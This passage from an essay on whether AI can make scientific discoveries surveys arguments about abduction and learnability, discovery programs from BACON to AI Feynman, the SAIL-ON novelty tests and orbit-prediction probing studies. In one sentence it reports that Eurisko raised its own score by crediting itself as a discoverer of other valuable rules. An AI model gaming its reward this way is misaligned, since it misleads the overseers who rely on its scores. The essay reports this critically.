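The crucial idea was the equivalence principle. In an elevator accelerating through empty space, the floor rises to meet any objects a passenger releases, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. Gravity has the same effect. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent within a small region.

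Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. He thinks it might also notice that the constant speed of light in electromagnetic theory conflicts with Newton's absolute time. By dropping one assumption at a time, a program could also find the mistake that delayed Einstein for two years. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to give Newton's law for weak gravity. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that Zahavy also grants models ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a disease. He denies them only "manipulative abduction", the invention of a cause for which language has no template yet.

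The first premise is true of errors but leaves out another kind of clue. In Newton's theory an object has two masses. Its gravitational mass m₁ determines how hard gravity pulls it, and its inertial mass m₂ determines how strongly it resists acceleration, so it falls with acceleration (m₁/m₂)g, where g is the strength of gravity. Newton's pendulum experiments showed that m₁/m₂ is 1 to within about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later narrowed this to one part in a billion. Newton's theory doesn't explain why two different properties should agree so closely, but the equivalence principle does. A learner that only reduces its prediction errors would have ignored the coincidence, but a program could also look for agreements that a theory leaves unexplained.

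Zahavy considers a version of this reply, that Einstein was compressing two laws into one. He answers that the theory became more complicated before it became simpler, and that a program searching for short descriptions might have added Vulcan instead. This is a difficulty for a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but much less so for one that keeps several unpromising candidates for a while, as Einstein did with his unsatisfactory draft.

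The third and fourth premises have attracted more criticism because they make imagined sensation necessary. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant of nature. The units grow with frequency, so at high frequencies there is rarely enough heat energy for even one, and the total stays finite. Planck worked with equations and a method for counting arrangements, and did not need to imagine how anything felt. Balani and Panda also say he had no data set to compress, which is less convincing because physicists had measured the spectrum of hot objects and his formula had to reproduce it.

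Deriving general relativity may not require Einstein's elevator thought experiment. According to Balani and Panda, a critic named Zheng-Xin has pointed out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, largely by deduction. But Feynman already knew which equations he was looking for, so his derivation shows that another route exists but doesn't show that anyone would have found it first.

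In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) argues that a good representation can substitute for bodily experience. A diagram may expose a pattern that is hard to see in the equations, and a system that can read the diagram can use the pattern whether or not it has a body. Farmer concentrates on one kind of abduction, the proposal that two separately developed structures are the same. A case counts only if the prompt does not supply the match, the model states exactly which parts correspond, the match has a consequence that others can check, and the checking comes after the proposal.

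Farmer describes one such case. A model was given a figure about gravitational memory, the lasting displacement that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. It proposed that the mathematical structure at the centre of the figure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer says that a single instance can refute the claim that models can never do this, but can't show how often they succeed. The match also connected two structures that people had already worked out, so it was not a new concept in the way that spacetime curvature was. Yet Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may also have been a connection between known things, because Einstein recognised inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity, and this would make the gap between his achievement and the model's smaller than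 it looks.

Balani and Panda argue that a system will abandon a rule only once its errors carry a physical penalty, and that a model with fixed weights incurs none. They cite results in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as tasks became causally harder, while the spread of the model's output probabilities hardly changed. The model was apparently just as confident when it was wrong. This is a serious weakness in the first of the five steps, noticing an anomaly. But a harness that compares predictions with outcomes and returns the failures to the model also supplies a signal of error, without any physical penalty.

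*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) turns part of the dispute into an experiment. It divides a jump into four steps and tests the first two: abandoning a default answer that breaks the stated constraints, and producing a correct one instead. In a test of 14 models on 259 problems, several models correctly overrode their usual answer. But the experimenters had supplied the constraints. Coming up with the constraints and the range of possible answers was the larger part of Einstein's achievement, and how a model would do this for itself remains open.

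Farmer most plainly states the prediction that would test Zahavy's position. If abduction in science requires a body, no system that works only with representations should ever perform it, however large it is. A text-only model that proposed a new physical principle would refute this, provided the principle was not already in its training data. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that outsiders usually cannot check whether it was, because developers do not let them search the data, and that claims of new science by language models therefore fail Popper's requirement that scientific claims be refutable. Sceptics also make a claim that cannot be refuted if they answer every success by saying the idea must have been somewhere in the data. Hassabis's proposal to train a model only on physics from before general relativity would avoid this problem.

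Even if Zahavy is right, his conclusion does not apply to all machines. He recommends giving AI systems world models, which are simulations they can act in, so that a program could cut the elevator's cable and observe the result. He also limits the proposal to the physical sciences. In mathematics, he says, an abstract landscape of formal systems would take the place of physical experience, so a new proof by a language model is not evidence for or against his claim about physics.

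### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation. They deny that anyone can recreate it in practice by learning from data. Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who receives examples of situations together with what people did in them, and has to find a program that behaves in a human-like way.

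The assumptions favour the engineer. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that exists or ever will, and a suitable program definitely exists. The program she finds also has to do only slightly better than chance. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might choose any of 10 of them in a given situation. Random guessing then produces a human-like behaviour 1% of the time. The program has to beat that by at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, a score of 1.0001% is enough, and the method has to find such a program only some of the time.

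Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method can do this, where tractable means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They build on Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 result about a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit. The solver is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which. Hirahara showed that telling these cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

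Suppose Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. She could feed it the examples from the puzzle as if they were human behaviour, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this many times. If a perfect program exists, her method will eventually produce one that beats chance. If none exists, every program it produces will do about as well as random guessing. She could therefore solve Hirahara's puzzle in a reasonable time by counting the correct predictions. This contradicts his result, so she cannot have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" and not a likeness of a human mind.

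In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the flaw in the step that uses the puzzle's examples in place of human behaviour. A method that works on human behaviour need not work on arbitrary data, so its failure on the puzzle is not a contradiction. The proof does establish that no tractable method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate, but computer scientists had known something close to this since the 1980s. Some of the unlearnable patterns come from cryptographic functions, which are designed so that nobody can work backwards from their output.

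Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The same steps then lead to the conclusion that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. The networks succeeded partly because their design gives them an inductive bias that suits the structure of natural images. The same steps would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

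Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that no inductive bias suits it. One possible repair starts from the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms, some of which may be impossible to learn from their results alone. But people usually do this on paper, and Guerzhoy notes that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and perhaps nobody will ever find the right bias.

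Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that current systems are already impressive. They expect such systems to look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones, and they cite cases where this happened. But occasional failures are weak support for such a strong theorem. The engineer's program only had to do slightly better than random guessing, and language models predict what people write next far better than that.

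The theorem also depends on the unproved assumption that some problems in a huge class called NP have no fast solution. Hirahara's puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to every problem in NP. Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that arguments of this type rely on the conjecture that P ≠ NP or on a similar conjecture that also covers algorithms using random numbers. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not disprove either conjecture. The hypothesis was that one NP problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time, but a problem can take less than exponential time and still be intractable. For example, with n = 10,000, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps needs about 10³⁰ of them, while one that takes n³ steps needs 10¹². The refutation does weaken the further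 claim that a learner would need "astronomical" resources, because NP-hardness alone does not show how fast the required resources grow.

### Which arguments would apply to people too

Guerzhoy (2026) applies intractability arguments to the origin of humans. If physical processes produced people, and producing anything with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. This doesn't quite answer van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution never had to match a given pattern of behaviour. Children do have to match one when they learn the language around them, and they manage it from limited examples, presumably because of inborn structure. Such structure is an inductive bias of the sort that the proof leaves out.

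Without a suitable bias, people face the same limits as machines. A physicist cannot find every law that a short program could generate, just as a codebreaker cannot break every cipher. What the theorem establishes, like Fodor's argument, applies to people too, and neither explains why people could discover laws if machines could not. Discovery also does not require human-like behaviour. A program that explained Mercury's orbit by a route no physicist would take might fail Dr Ingenia's test completely and still have the right law.

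The physicist Roger Penrose has used Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof to argue that human thought involves something no computer can do. His position requires physics in the brain that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found any.

Larson, Deutsch and Zahavy make claims about particular methods, and experiments can test those claims. Guerzhoy sorted the best-known arguments against language models and found that surprisingly many amount to the claim that a network cannot learn some ability from a feasible amount of data, even when their proponents had framed them as matters of principle. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a world model. A large enough network can represent such a model, so the open question is whether it can learn one from text.

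Claims like this can be disproved quickly. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the task was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3 learned simple arithmetic from text the same year. Addition was not a new concept, but the case shows that one model's failures are weak evidence about what the next can learn.

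## Programs built to discover laws and cope with novelty, 1976 to 2023

While philosophers argued about whether a machine could discover anything, some researchers built programs to attempt it. Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the founders of AI, believed that scientific discovery was a form of ordinary problem solving. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) pointed out that an expert's powerful methods come from knowing a field well, so nobody has them in a new field. A pioneer has to work like a novice, by trial and error with a few hints about where to look next, which a program can also do.

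### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley began the BACON programs in the late 1970s. The name honours the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wanted science to work upwards from data. BACON takes a table of measurements and looks for a combination of them that stays constant. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules:

- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
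- If one rises while the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has this value.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. Take three imaginary planets that obey the law exactly:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
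| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these to get D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. BACON then applies the last rule and hypothesizes that D³/P² is the same for every planet. Simon and colleagues also ran the program on figures for the six planets known in Kepler's time. With distances in multiples of the Earth's and periods in days, D³/P² was 0.0000075 for each.

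Laws with more quantities take several rounds. For the gas law, BACON first keeps the amount of gas n at 1 and the temperature T at 300, varies the pressure p, and finds that pressure times volume, pV, stays at 2,496. It repeats this at other temperatures and finds that pV/T is always 8.32. It then varies the amount too and finds the full law, pV/(nT) = 8.32.

BACON can also introduce a property that nobody has measured. Suppose an experimenter joins pairs of blocks with a spring, stretches it and lets go. For each pair, the ratio of the two accelerations is constant. When block A is the first of the pair, the ratios are 1.2 with B, 0.8 with C, 1.6 with D and 1.8 with E. BACON stores these numbers as a new property of blocks B to E. It then makes B the first block and finds ratios of 0.667 with C, 1.33 with D and 1.5 with E. Each ratio equals the second block's stored number divided by B's.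 One number per block can therefore be used to predict the ratio for every pair, and physicists call that number inertial mass.

The first four numbers were set by definition, but the next three ratios could have been wrong, so the property is more than a label. The property also shortens the description, since 100 blocks form 4,950 pairs but need only 100 masses. BACON arrived at specific heat, electrical resistance and the refractive index in the same way. These concepts were new to the program, though physicists had known them for a century or more.

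It handled anomalies poorly. Simon and colleagues acknowledged that the 1981 version could ignore small errors but could not deal with large departures from a pattern, or withdraw a law it had generalised too far. Jan Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, partly fixed this by searching for the limits of each law. It changed one variable in steps that doubled in size until the law failed, then halved the steps to locate the exact point of failure.

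In one simulated experiment, FAHRENHEIT mixed 0.1 kg of water at 30 °C with 5 kg of mercury. Its law for the final temperature held only if the mercury started between −18 and 142 °C. At those limits, the law gives final temperatures of about 0 and 100 °C, the freezing and boiling points of water. The program had found the limits of its law but had no concept of ice or steam to explain them.

### Who chose the variables

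The best-known objection to BACON is that people had done the hard part before the program started. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that human thinking depends on turning chaotic impressions into a useful description. They argued that traditional AI skipped this step by starting from descriptions that programmers had written by hand, and BACON was one of their main examples.

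BACON's table for Kepler's law had two columns of numbers, both relevant to the law. One of them, "distance from the Sun", depended on an earlier discovery, because astronomers could work out the relative distances only after Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre. The figures were also cleaner than the ones Kepler had. For Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it enters water or glass, Simon and colleagues gave BACON the sines of the angles. Scholars had measured the angles since Ptolemy in the second century, but took many more centuries to think of using sines.

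Chalmers and colleagues rejected the idea that a separate module could be added to BACON later to supply the descriptions. They argued that a good description depends on what one is trying to understand, so perception and reasoning have to shape each other continually.

Simon and his colleagues had two answers to the 1992 critique, both of which predated it. They had said that BACON covered only the search for regularities in data, and not other parts of discovery such as designing experiments, inventing instruments and forming theories. They also had evidence that people search in much the same way. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

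This supports Simon's claim about the search, but it supports the critics at least as much. Kepler published his first attempt at such a rule in 1596 and found the right one in 1618. More than a quarter of people in a laboratory can find it from bare numbers, so most of those 22 years must have gone into something other than searching for the formula. The comparison is rough, because Kepler had other work and tried many other ideas, including musical harmonies, but choosing which two quantities to compare was probably harder than finding the relation between them.

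### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's AM, his 1976 doctoral project at Stanford, chose its own topics in pure mathematics and had no measurements to explain. According to Langley and Zytkow, it started with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, that proposed tasks involving these concepts. AM listed each task with the reasons for it, for example that a concept was worth generalising because it had proved so useful, and then carried out whichever task had the best reasons.

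AM had a short program that tested whether two lists were equal by checking that their first items matched and that the rest of one list equaled the rest of the other. One of AM's heuristics was to make a test less strict by removing a condition. Without the condition on the first items, the program checked only that both lists ended together. It now tested whether two lists had the same length, and AM went on from this to reach the natural numbers.

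AM went on to arithmetic. It inverted multiplication to get the concept of a divisor, and another heuristic led it to examine extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. The numbers with exactly two are the primes. In an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, as well as the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It found theorems by noticing patterns in examples and could not prove them.

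Then AM's new concepts became less and less interesting. Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, blamed the heuristics, which Lenat had written with sets in mind. AM moved into number theory but could not produce strong new heuristics for it. Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to remove this limit by treating heuristics as concepts that it could alter and test.

Eurisko's one famous success came in 1981, when Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller and won with a fleet unlike anyone else's. The organisers changed the rules for the following year and he won again. But Lenat had reviewed the results every morning and steered the program, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Eurisko also produced a heuristic that raised its own score without discovering anything, by adding its name to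 the list of discoverers of other valuable rules.

Critics had trouble telling how much of AM's success came from its general method. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques obscure despite its impressive performance, and used it as an example of AI research built on large programs whose theoretical content nobody had stated clearly. Lenat conceded that some of the rules were very large, but said he had described the program's overall control correctly. He agreed that the obscure parts, which wrote and tested small programs, were central to how AM worked.

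Lenat and Brown reached a similar conclusion about those small programs. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic, so removing a line often left another meaningful piece of mathematics, as it did with the equality test. The heuristics were longer and lacked this connection to Lisp, so random changes to them nearly always produced nonsense. For Eurisko, Lenat had to design a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of separate parts, so that small changes would make sense again.

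Lisp supplied much of AM's inductive bias. Useful mathematical concepts are short in Lisp and lie close to one another, so even a crude search will find some of them. The bias stopped helping when AM reached concepts that were longer or farther apart. DreamCoder, built almost half a century later, avoids part of the problem because it judges concepts by description length instead of by a person's rules about what is interesting.

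In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach by amazingly simple methods. The automated mathematicians people expected to follow it never appeared.

### Adam, Eureqa and AI Feynman

Later programs did better with real experiments and harder equations. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported in *Science* on Adam, a laboratory robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions took place in yeast but did not know which genes produced the enzymes responsible. Adam worked on these gaps in a fixed cycle:

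1. It looked up genes that produce the same enzyme in other species, and searched for yeast genes with a similar sequence.
2. It worked out from a logical model of yeast metabolism how a strain without the suspected gene should grow, and which added nutrients should make a difference.
3. It picked such strains from a freezer, grew them with different nutrients, and measured the growth.
4. It used the results to decide whether the hypothesis stood up, and which experiment to run next.

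Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its measurements supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. King's team then tested some of the conclusions by hand. In one case they confirmed that three different genes could produce the same enzyme, which may be why biologists who removed one gene at a time had missed these genes.

Unlike BACON and AM, Adam found things that nobody knew, and it tested its hypotheses on living cells rather than a prepared table of data. But every hypothesis had the form "gene X produces enzyme Y", and people had supplied the concepts of gene and enzyme, the model of metabolism and the list of gaps. The achievement most resembles the discovery of Neptune, which also filled in a missing item in an existing scheme.

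Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University published the method behind Eureqa in the same issue of *Science*. The method starts with random equations, keeps those that do best, and changes and combines them over many generations. Schmidt and Lipson wanted it to find quantities that stay constant as a system moves, such as energy. This was difficult because some expressions are constant whatever the data. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for any angle x, regardless of the physics of the system.

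They solved this by scoring an equation on how well it predicts the way one variable changes with another. For a weight on a spring with position x and velocity v, if v² + cx² is constant for some number c, then v must change with x at the rate −cx/v, and the program can compare this rate with the measurements. The expression sin²x + cos²x gives no rate, so it scores nothing.

Schmidt and Lipson's program used motion-tracking data to find the equations for the energy of a pendulum and of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically. The search for the double pendulum's equation took 30 to 40 hours of computing, or seven to eight hours when they started it with pieces of equations from simpler systems.

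Schmidt and Lipson said that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer disputed this in 2012, arguing that the scoring method had effectively built in parts of classical mechanics. People had also chosen to track angles and speeds, which affected what the program could find. It found geometrical constraints from positions alone, but it needed velocities to find energy.

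AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark of MIT published in 2020, added knowledge of what physical formulas tend to look like. One test was Newton's law of gravitation, as a table listing the constant G, two masses and the three coordinates of each body, along with the force. That makes nine variables, too many for a blind search, so the program reduced them:

1. It used the units of measurement to combine the nine variables into six pure numbers.
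2. It trained a neural network to imitate the unknown formula, and found from the network's behaviour that only the differences between certain coordinates mattered. This left four numbers.
3. It found that the formula was a product of two parts, one depending on the masses and the other on the distances.
4. It fitted the mass part directly. For the distance part, it first took the reciprocal, which turned it into a simple sum of squares.

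AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while Eureqa, the best earlier software, recovered 71. On a harder set of 20, AI Feynman raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. But each table contained exactly the variables in the answer, with their units, and physicists had taken centuries to settle on many of those variables. AI Feynman did BACON's job far better than BACON, but the objection of Chalmers and colleagues applies to it just as much.

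### SAIL-ON: changing the rules midway

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran SAIL-ON from 2019 to 2023 to develop AI that could cope with unannounced changes, the step that the earlier programs left out. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the call for proposals, defines novelty as a situation that violates assumptions about agents, the environment or how they interact. It lists approaches that had failed to handle novelty: expert systems were brittle, programs meant to adapt old solutions only retrieved them, and self-driving cars handled surprises only after engineers had retrained them.

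*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reviews the SAIL-ON programme, in which ten teams designed agents and six other teams designed the novelties, with a firewall between them. Earlier researchers had often invented the novelties for their own systems, so the novelties were not truly unexpected. The SAIL-ON evaluators used image recognition and games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and sorted changes into eight types. In chess, for example, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, capturing a piece might also remove the capturing player's piece, or captured pieces might return after a delay.

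In each trial, an agent played a series of ordinary games, and then the rules changed permanently at a point the agent did not know in advance. The evaluators measured whether the agent reported a change only after it happened, and how long this took. They measured recovery by dividing the agent's success after the change by a standard program's success before it. For example, if the standard program won 60% of its games before the change and the agent won 45% after it, the score would be 0.75.

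Monopoly gives the clearest published figures. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, entered an agent that looked only one move ahead. It kept a list of expected rents, dice probabilities and similar quantities, and updated its estimates when the game departed from them. In an independent evaluation against three standard opponents, it won 76% of its games before any change. Afterwards it did as follows:

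| What changed | Trials in which it correctly detected the change (easy, medium, hard) | Games it won afterwards (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Values, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Layout, such as the order of properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |
| New classes of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |

The agent was best at detecting changed values, because Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had given it a list of values. With the hardest new classes, it won 29% of games, while a competing agent won 43%. Four equal players would each win 25%. The contrast between changed values and new classes resembles the one between Neptune and general relativity, but the evaluators kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell why some classes were harder than others.

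Agents also sometimes performed well after changes they had failed to detect. The agent missed most of the medium and hard changes in layout but won more games than before, probably because it read the current layout from the game on every turn. Another Monopoly agent, in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), detected 73.8% of the hidden changes without a false alarm, and its win rate did not always fall when it missed one. Looking back on the whole programme, Holder and colleagues report that reacting well did not depend directly on detecting changes accurately, and that being able to describe a change did not significantly help agents adapt to it.

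That result is some evidence against the idea that an agent must form a hypothesis to cope with a surprise. But an agent playing a game is judged on whether it wins, and it can often win without knowing what has changed. Similarly, an astronomer who only corrected the tables of Uranus every few years would have predicted the planet's position well but would not have discovered Neptune.

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) compared agents with people. They made eight kinds of change to Angry Birds, a game in which the player launches birds from a slingshot at pigs, and applied each to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling. The 47 volunteers, who had little or no experience of the game, noticed the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first level where it appeared.

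When gravity pointed upwards, people had four levels and passed 92% of the last two. Ten of the eleven agents passed at most 1%, even though they had 40 levels to practise on. The eleventh, which shot at random, passed 3%. When the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, people passed 97% and none of the agents passed any levels.

Much of this failure came from one tool, supplied by Gamage and colleagues, that calculated how to aim at a target under normal conditions. The learning agents relied on it. When gravity was reversed, the tool gave the wrong answer, and the agents could choose new targets but had no way to correct the calculation. In a different test, where some blocks became magnetic, one learning agent reached 75% in its later levels, compared with 69% for people. However, the agent had far more practice, and the experimenters had told it when the change occurred.

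Language models have made agents more flexible since SAIL-ON ended. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. They looked at how an agent had solved a task, found a condition the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a folder, and changed it without telling the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97% of one set of tasks before such changes and 74.5% after them. Across seven models, the average on that set fell from 84% to 53%.

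The size of the fall depends on which tasks Singh and colleagues selected, and stronger models have appeared since. The agents' behavior is more informative than the size of the fall. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their approach. Telling them what had changed recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Training on changed tasks reduced this failure, which lies between the first step and the third.

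Some researchers are instead designing learning methods that respond to surprise. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) presents a system that creates new candidate rules when it observes something it did not predict, and drops rules that make false predictions. In one run in MiniHack, a game environment, its prediction error fell to zero within 20 steps.

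### Which steps people supplied

Every one of these programs did something that had once seemed to need a scientist, and people prepared the way for each of them:

| Program | Noticing an anomaly | Deciding what matters | Forming a hypothesis | Testing it | Applying it to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | People chose the problem | People | Program | Program, without comparing rival theories | Program, within ranges that people set |
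| AM | No anomalies | People's heuristics | Program | Program, on examples only | Program, with fewer and fewer results |
| Adam | People listed the gaps | People | Program, in one fixed form | Program | People checked the results |
| Eureqa | People chose the system | People | Program | Program | People carried results over to the next system |
| AI Feynman | People chose the problem | People | Program | Program | Not part of the test |
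| SAIL-ON agents | Program, unreliably | Mostly people | Program, mostly within known categories | Program, by playing on | Program, in later games |

The second column is the most consistent. Nobody had a general method for getting from an unfamiliar situation to a short list of relevant quantities, so researchers chose them by hand each time. The successes added up to so little because a program that needs a specialist to prepare every new problem can speed up the specialist's work but can't handle the next unexpected situation on its own.

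AM and the Angry Birds agents both failed because they could not revise something that people had given them at the start. AM chose its own topics but still ran out of ideas, because its heuristics and its language suited only the first part of the area it explored. The Angry Birds agents had a symbolic description of every object on the screen, but one part of their physics was fixed. Computing power was also a limit, though more of it would not have led BACON to use sines.

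Human scientists also start with other people's work. Le Verrier had Bouvard's tables, and Kepler had Tycho Brahe's observations. But they could question what they had received, as Le Verrier did with Bouvard's treatment of the old sightings. No program from BACON to the SAIL-ON agents could do this except within limits its designers had foreseen.

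## Training experiments: does a network that predicts orbits learn gravitation?

People chose the variables for BACON and AI Feynman, but a neural network that learns from raw positions has to form its own internal quantities, and force might be one of them. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on tides and falling apples. Researchers can train a network to predict orbits, as Kepler did, and then look for Newton's force among its internal quantities.

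Commercial language models are poor subjects for this test because they were trained on physics textbooks. In a training experiment, the experimenter generates all the data, so the network cannot have been trained on a written statement of the law. The experimenter also knows the true law and can compare it with what the network has learned.

### Predicting orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, varying the masses and the size and shape of the orbits. They recorded the positions of the star and planets at intervals of either a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next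 position.

The network predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² (the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than that of guessing that each planet stays where it is.

In Newtonian mechanics, the next position follows from the state of the system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on this state when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe:

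1. They picked a simple formula that turns the state into a single number, and calculated the number at one point in each of 100 orbits.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on these 100 examples, which means they trained it a little further so that it would output this number instead of the next position.
3. They did the same with 99 other formulas, which gave them 100 different copies.
4. They gave every copy the same new orbits, and measured how similar its answers were for each pair of orbits.
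5. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

How a copy generalizes from its 100 examples to new orbits reveals its inductive bias. Any smooth formula based on the state gives nearly the same number for two orbits in nearly the same state, and the copies should too. But the copies often gave such orbits different answers, and gave similar answers to orbits in very different states.

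### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network could predict force itself. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

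They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To see what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
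| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave the search an oracle's predictions instead, it found Newton's law all five times, so the search did not cause the errors.

They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers. A simpler explanation is that the predictions followed no compact law, and the regression fitted a different formula to each sample.

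The oracle had the advantage of receiving the masses, while the network received only positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the positions contain little information about m₁. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network the true force at two points in each test system, which left distance as the only factor that changed. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that each body visibly moved the other. The formula for this network was m₁/e^r, which at least decreases with distance but is still wrong.

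The experimenters found something similar in the board game Othello. After training on 20 million games, five types of network chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the experimenters fine-tuned networks to output the board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had apparently retained little beyond what they needed to predict moves.

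The Othello results also show that a network can score poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. Pretraining did not improve the transformer's probe scores, but it raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

### Whether fine-tuning erased the force

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network's weights. They instead trained a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity.

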